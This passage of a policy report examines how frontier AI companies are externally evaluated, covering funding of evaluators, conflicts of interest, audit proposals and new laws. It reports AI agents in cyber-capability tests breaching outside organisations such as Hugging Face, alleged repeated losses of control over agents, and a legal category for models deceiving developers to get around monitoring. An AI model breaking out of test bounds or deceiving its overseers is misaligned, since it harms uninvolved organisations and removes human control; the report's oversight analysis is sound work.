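If each of 200 employees with access independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 18.1%. Adding six evaluators with the same individual risk raises it to 18.6%, so the company would reduce its risk much more by removing access from 50 employees than by turning the evaluators away. Evaluators would add more risk if they were more likely than staff to cause a leak, perhaps because they work for rivals or store files on a weaker network. With a 1% chance each, six evaluators would raise the total to about 23%. A company that fears this could reasonably insist on better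 security at the evaluator's office before granting access.

The danger to outsiders is better documented. The tests run with Irregular breached the systems of at least three organisations, or at least four if the website in OpenAI's account was not one of Anthropic's three. None had agreed to take part. Companies and governments therefore have strong grounds to demand isolation and live monitoring whenever anyone tests a powerful model's hacking ability. The demands should apply equally to developers, because the Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own test and Anthropic shared responsibility for the failures it found.

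These risks don't justify giving a company a veto over a report's conclusions or placing an employee at every interview. Neither measure would have disconnected Irregular's machines from the internet. A security rule looks more like a pretext when the company cannot name the leak it prevents, or applies it to evaluators but not to its own staff with the same access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give evaluators specific reasons for refusing access, which would make such cases easier to spot, especially if the evaluators could publish the reasons.

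## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and how could they be made independent?

AI companies usually choose who evaluates them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that most outside evaluations happen because a company has agreed to them or paid for them, so the company controls the terms. The evaluator may then depend on the company for money, access, future work or jobs, and removing one of these dependencies can leave the others in place.

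### Money, access, future work and jobs

Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, which became its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies have given METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. OpenAI offers its outside assessors cash, credits for using its models, or both.

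Credits from an AI company may compromise an evaluator's independence as cash can, even though they can't be used to pay salaries. The Hugging Face investigators used $400,000 worth, which few nonprofits could easily have paid for. Credits also encourage evaluators to use a company's models to help study its other models.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out. Developers did 68% themselves, leaving about 166 for outsiders, or roughly two per system card. A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide much of the outside funding, and some evaluators receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The study was limited to what evaluators and funders had disclosed.

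Donations can raise doubts too. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both sides could be right, since not all of Anthropic's investors are executives. Outsiders could judge the criticism better if evaluators' major donors disclosed their stakes in AI companies.

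An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to work. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged that the worry that companies will stop inviting outsiders can influence what evaluators write. A donor can replace a company's fee, but unless a law requires access, the company decides who can test its unreleased models.

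The hope of future work can influence an evaluator even if its fee never depends on its findings. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $2 million a year and would normally keep it for another four years. If a harsh report makes the company 30 percentage points more likely to drop the evaluator, the report's expected cost to the evaluator is:

0.30 × 4 × $2 million = $2.4 million

That is more than the whole fee for the current year, even though payment under the contract does not depend on the result.

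Having several clients reduces this pressure, but companies may respond by sharing less. Boero reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team also has to keep its work secret from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

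Evaluators may also have worked for the companies they assess, or hope to in the future. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage of AVERI, the institute that ran the first double-blind test of Gemini. Former employees know where to look for problems, and some leave because they disagree with the company, so a past job there doesn't prove bias. But Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that the two groups often share friends, colleagues and ideas about AI risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture". Cooling-off periods, which delay moves between jobs, do little to change these shared ideas.

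### Accenture and the open letter

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work at Anthropic. It will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. Their combined investment would be about $400 million a year, around five times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

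Accenture and Anthropic were already in business together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large organisations use Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic (2025) called them one of the largest groups of Claude specialists in the world. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security product the two companies launched. If Faculty found serious faults in Claude, its report could hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic never complained.

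Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would have the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter set three minimum conditions:

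- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The letter does not forbid companies from paying evaluators, so Anthropic could pay Accenture a fixed fee without breaking the letter's conditions. The business group is much harder to reconcile with them, as Tom's Guide also suggested.

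Anthropic said it chose to fund Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Until then, it plans to try different arrangements, including pilots in which METR and other organisations use their own funds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It also expects AI companies to work with several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Using several evaluators would make it harder for one lenient firm to hide a problem, but only if their assignments overlap.

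In October Anthropic set a stricter standard. Boero reports that it wants evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still using Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture may be large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it is not independent in any ordinary sense, because it receives fees from Anthropic and sells Anthropic's products.

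OpenAI's policy that payment never depends on results meets one of the letter's conditions. But as long as OpenAI chooses its evaluators, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What would a frontier AI audit examine?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more formal system. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper has nearly 50 authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI. They know the work well, but their organisations could gain business from such audits.

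The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, such as deliberate cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model causing damage because it pursues the wrong goal; information security, including the theft of models or users' data; and harm that emerges from how people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. For each, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable regulations and the best practice in the industry.

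Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its software, computing hardware and decision-making. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor studies one part of a company and draws a conclusion about all of it. For instance, a public chatbot might be safe while staff use a more dangerous model internally. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so readers would make this mistake if they took it as a judgement of the whole company.

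Readers could use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. Unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which concern what evaluators receive and how long they have, an AAL also reflects how much the auditors had to accept on the company's word.

| Level | Evidence and access | What the auditors can judge | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI; matches the best current practice |
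| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Access deep enough to test the company's honesty | Whether the company has deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

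Audits at higher levels or with a wider scope require more access, which can include a model's internals, training details, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance documents and staff interviews. METR's current access at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, while OpenAI's pilots look more like AAL-1 because each covers only part of the company. METR sees only the systems that Anthropic opens to it, so it could not promise that Anthropic had hidden nothing.

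Companies could protect their most sensitive information by showing it to only a few of the auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The Hugging Face investigators found mistakes in their AI assistants' work, so auditors would have good reason to check such summaries carefully.

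Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed. They would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. This would have helped readers of METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which OpenAI was already changing during the review.

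After the audit, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or redacted version in a standard format, with the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. Public readers would still see only some of the evidence, but they could tell from the assurance level how thorough the auditors had been.

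Brundage and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could check that auditors had earned the level they claimed. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They say alternatives to having the company pay need urgent study, but they don't choose a payment system.

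### Independent verification organisations

In November, Kalkar and colleagues gave a detailed answer to the question of who should pay evaluators. In their proposal, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would check AI systems against set requirements, and a separate body would supervise it. Some American states have already passed laws on IVOs, but much of the proposed system does not exist.

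Kalkar and colleagues object that current plans concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They want IVOs to serve employers, schools and others that use AI, as well as the people it affects. Whether an evaluation is needed would depend on how the AI is used. For example, a company might need one before using a model to screen job applicants, but not before using the same model to draft emails.

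Each finding would apply to a particular version of a system in a particular setting, and a new version would need a fresh review. This would stop a company from using one good result to advertise all its products, but it could create a lot of work. Kalkar and colleagues say leading labs release a model about every two months. If five labs did this and organisations used each model in ten high-risk settings, IVOs would face 300 reviews a year.

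Companies would also lose much of their control over access. The process would work like this:

1. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that sets out its question, the version it will test, its methods and the information it needs.
2. A designation and oversight body checks that the request is proportionate and that the IVO can keep the information secure.
3. If the company objects, it has to suggest an alternative.
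4. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. If information is still missing, the IVO says what it could not assess and may conclude that there is too little evidence.

The last step prevents a company from passing by withholding information. The arbitration authority would also be useful in disputes such as the one between Apollo and OpenAI, which outsiders currently have to follow through social media posts.

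The designation body could be part of government or a separate institution. It would approve each IVO only for certain kinds of work, so an IVO qualified to judge classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to test a model's hacking ability. It would inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It would not carry out evaluations itself, but it could demand new tests at the IVO's expense or withdraw its approval. The designation body and the company would receive the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits.

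### A common fund

Under this plan, the law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund before their evaluations. A separately governed administrator would invite bids from IVOs, compare their expertise and security before considering price, and assign the work. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but couldn't choose its own IVO. The administrator would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages, with nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more faults.

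Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work, so a second team could check a doubtful result without being invited.

IVOs could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This rule would probably prohibit Accenture's current arrangement. It would probably also prohibit Goodfire's arrangement at OpenAI, if that counted as an IVO evaluation, because Goodfire helps correct the behaviour it studies.

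Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing ways of paying for oversight:

| Model | Who pays | Who controls the review | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Public companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | PCAOB inspects auditors, but companies still hire their own | The fees pay for oversight of auditors, not the audits themselves |
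| British "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The financial regulator orders the review; either it or the firm appoints the expert | Requires a regulator with similar powers over AI companies |
| US drug approvals | Drug companies, through compulsory fees | The Food and Drug Administration reviews the trial results and decides | Requires an agency that can assess frontier models |
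| Meta Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | A trust separates the board's members from Meta | The board still needs Meta to top up the money |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the vehicle industry | Research and review committees work separately from the funders | Requires some public money |

The closest precedents for the proposed fund are the PCAOB's compulsory fees and the Health Effects Institute's separate committees, though neither matches it exactly. If AI companies contributed voluntarily, they could stop after an embarrassing report, so Anthropic's support for pooled funding will help most if it includes support for a compulsory fee.

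A common fund would also give its administrator a great deal of power. AI companies might lobby to influence the administrator or keep fees low, and a careless administrator could assign poor evaluators to every company at once. Kalkar and colleagues want independent financial audits and a publicly accountable body to approve the budget. Bidding could also take too long for a company about to release a model, so the administrator might have to keep several qualified IVOs ready and assign them by rotation, which the proposal allows.

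### Accountants, rating agencies and bank examiners

American public companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, so payment by the company does not always make an audit worthless. But accounting has had conflicts of interest much like Accenture's. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work.

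The comparison with financial auditing supports separating evaluation from consulting, but it makes AI auditing sound easier than it is. An accountant has established rules for what counts as income and can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance. Nobody has an equally reliable way to confirm that a model has no hidden goals. Annual accounts also describe a year that has ended, while a company can change a model a few days after its evaluation.

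Credit-rating agencies are the most worrying example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate securities and could switch to another agency if they did not get the top rating. Some risky mortgage securities received that rating, and investors relied on it until the housing market collapsed. The government had already designated these agencies, so a licence by itself is weak protection.

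Shopping around can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent. A company with a flaw that hires *k* evaluators and publishes only the best report has this chance of obtaining a clean one:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

The chance is 20% with one evaluator, 49% with three and 67% with five. Assigning evaluators through a fund would prevent this, and a public register of every evaluation a company starts would make it easier to detect.

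AI companies have less reason to shop for a favorable report than the banks had to shop for credit ratings, because few customers currently insist on one. AI companies can also often refuse to be evaluated. Shopping would become a bigger problem if laws, insurers or government buyers began to require favorable reports. Losses eventually revealed that credit ratings were wrong, but a bad evaluation of a rare but catastrophic AI risk might go unnoticed for years.

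Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners. It reasons that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside to spot dangers before they harm the public. Boero notes that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect.

The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand records and order a bank to change what it does, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can do neither. Its team is also tiny. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said large banks have teams of examiners with rotating staff, and Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

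METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, whereas American bank examination reports are generally confidential. This partly makes up for METR's lack of legal power, because public criticism may persuade a company to act. Even legal power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

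### Objections and replies

There may be too few experts to do this work well. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Both proposals would let evaluators form consortia or subcontract specialist work, and both call for a system for recognising qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues would test evaluators' skills, sometimes by slipping practice cases into their normal work without telling them. These measures will take time, and more money may at first just move people from one evaluator to another. For the next few years, it would make sense to reserve the most thorough audits for the most capable models and most dangerous uses.

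The methods are also immature. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that scientists have no stable consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, and that some new safety practices may undermine established risk management. A licensed evaluator could therefore follow the approved method perfectly and still learn little. Kalkar and colleagues reply that evaluators should begin with what they can already verify, add requirements as methods improve, and admit when no reliable method exists. For instance, auditors can already check whether a company followed its own release procedure, even if they cannot prove that its model is honest.

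Some critics think the industry has already captured its evaluators. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations, a favourite project of people worried about extinction from AI, ended up helping AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluation will make it normal for companies to decide which questions outsiders ask. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports shows that evaluators can still challenge companies, but a company may tolerate criticism of its reasoning more readily than a demand to stop a release. Independent funding would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it, because evaluators would still need access from the companies and come from the same small community.

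Funding for evaluators is also uncertain. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the field needs a viable business model. Companies that sell evaluations could prefer quick checklists to slow investigations, so both proposals call for someone to inspect the quality of the work.

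A weak audit could also make people too confident. Krell said that when auditors have time to examine only part of a large system, the rest can become "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Assurance levels, expiry conditions and narrow findings help, but a headline may reduce them to "independent experts approve new model". METR has already had to correct an exaggerated view of its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not amount to audits. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that they would affect release decisions.

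## What do laws and public agreements require?

At the start of December 2026, no American law on frontier AI yet required companies to let in outside evaluators. Illinois will be the first state to require it, starting in 2028. The rules already in force mostly cover what companies must publish, although the European Union also empowers its officials to test models. After something has gone wrong, investigators and courts can demand evidence that companies did not volunteer.

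### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

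A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the redacted information for five years. Readers should therefore know that something is missing, but they have only the company's explanation of why.

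SB 53's redaction rule covers documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, but it does not give evaluators any right to speak. When METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring, the law did not entitle them to disclose what OpenAI had cut. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

Earlier drafts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk says Governor Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). They repealed and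 replaced the original article.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it requires a transparency report much like California's, including the question about outside evaluators and nearly the same grounds for redaction. Companies must also report serious incidents within 72 hours to the Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

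### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the other two states' laws because it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, also describes it as the first American law to require such audits.

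The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the duty from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which sells Anthropic's products but doesn't necessarily own part of the company.

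The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, not whether its models are dangerous. If a company's framework promises five tests before each release, the auditor would have to find out whether the company ran all five, but not whether they were the right tests. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a stricter framework.

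Even so, the auditor could answer questions that outsiders currently cannot. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. OpenAI's embedded evaluators are not assigned to make this assessment.

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't specifically mention staff interviews or access to the model. An auditor could argue that some model access is necessary, but the Act appoints nobody to settle the dispute. The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues does include an arbitration authority.

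Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the kinds of information they reviewed. The grounds for redaction are the same as in California. The company makes and explains the redactions, and it may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. METR's right to contest Anthropic's redactions in public therefore goes beyond what the Act guarantees.

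State officials may not see much more than the public. The Act requires the company to send the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, and to give them access "with redactions" if they ask. But another clause exempts any unredacted report held by these officials from public-records requests. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some complete reports, perhaps through an investigation, but did not clearly give them a right to one.

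Officials will also receive summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. The Act requires the state to let only staff with "a specific need to know" see these summaries, and exempts them from public-records requests too.

The Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). As far as is publicly known, the attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm. It might still qualify under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls. That category applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

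Fines reach at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court treated each missed audit as one violation, a company that skipped ten annual audits would owe no more than:

$1 million + 9 × $3 million = $28 million

A company just large enough to be covered would have about $5 billion in revenue over those ten years, so the fines would cost it less than 0.6% of that. For the largest companies, bad publicity would probably be a stronger reason to comply.

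Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states now have a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The states' rules on transparency reports and redactions are worded similarly enough to fit the description of a national standard, but their audit rules are still a patchwork. Illinois could eventually accept compliance with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires substantially equivalent audits.

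### California's rules for evaluators

California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about evaluators. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider an IVO's expertise, its independence from the company and its handling of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after a security lapse or a misleading audit report.

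No company has to use an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, which announced the signing of his bill, describes the system as voluntary. The law gives an IVO no right to see anything, so its access would depend on a contract. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, and must explain any redactions. But the law does not require it to publish what it found at any particular company.

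A company might hire an IVO anyway because a good audit could help it defend itself in a lawsuit, though it wouldn't give the company immunity. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, one clause lets the court treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether OpenAI had followed the framework that SB 53 requires would probably count, but METR's search for misaligned behaviour in a training run probably would not, unless it was also meant to establish compliance.

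Registered auditors cannot assess their own work or take on a company if a financial or business relationship would be likely to impair their judgement. They cannot assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept a job there only while they are working on the audit.

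AB 1405 contains a version of meta-transparency, since the auditor's report must list anything in the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess, along with material gaps in evidence or access. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A board member could therefore learn that auditors had been refused important records without the public finding out.

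Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to California, which can remove the auditor from its register after giving notice and a chance to put things right. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their own profession's standards. Neither California nor Illinois will have both a register of auditors and a compulsory audit of frontier developers, since California will have only the register and Illinois only the audit.

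### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most heavily when they carry "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, one-tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, but leaves open whether outsiders should take part.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that sign it. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. The code allows two main exceptions:

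- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception avoids repeating work on minor updates, but the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is similar enough. The second allows for the shortage of experts, but a company could also get no applicants because it offered poor terms.

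Charnock and colleagues showed that the code's wording on access is loose enough that signatories can give very little. Signatories send the Commission a detailed report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

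Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still obey the EU AI Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

The Commission can evaluate a company's model without its agreement. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through the model's usual interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

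The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market.

This is the strongest legal access that any public body has to frontier models, but the public may not learn much from it. The Act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and does not require them to publish a full account of each evaluation. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

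### Promises and bills in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

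The companies have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as keeping the promise. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts its four embedded assessments towards the accord, though people would normally expect an external auditor to look at the whole company. Without an enforceable standard, it is hard to say that OpenAI has broken the accord by starting with something narrower.

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. Consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to mislead the public, so a company that advertised independent audits but did not have them might be sued over the advertising. SB 53 and the Illinois Act also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

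CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported in mid-November that members of Congress were debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Depending on how the bill defines a security audit, it might not cover questions such as whether a model deceives its developers. Until Congress passes a law, the federal government relies mainly on the voluntary agreements described earlier to test models before release.

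### Subpoenas and lawsuits

An investigator with a subpoena can demand information that an embedded evaluator has to ask for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

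The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and can cover documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply. The answers are generally confidential, so the public may learn little unless the FTC brings a case or publishes a settlement.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). CNA calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. No court has tested the suit's allegations.

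In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that this broke its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen a flawed test environment, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

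Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, including in the Hugging Face incident, but has not answered detailed questions about what happened. Some incidents allegedly involved government databases with sensitive health information, and others involved OpenAI's own infrastructure. Press reports describe them variously as "cyber incidents" and losses of control, so the 80 may range from serious break-ins to minor breaches of a test's rules. If the number is right, the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI examined only one of at least 80 incidents in depth.

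California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

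The complaint describes that cooperation very differently, alleging that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, the state had received less in two months, even with subpoena power, than the Hugging Face investigators got in six days. OpenAI had invited those investigators, and it had much less reason to help a state that might sue.

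A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California could ask for the Slack messages that OpenAI's embedded evaluators cannot read, or for minutes of the meetings where executives discussed the test environment. It could question an engineer whose informal remark Apollo could not publish without an attestation. OpenAI could object, but a judge would rule on the objection.

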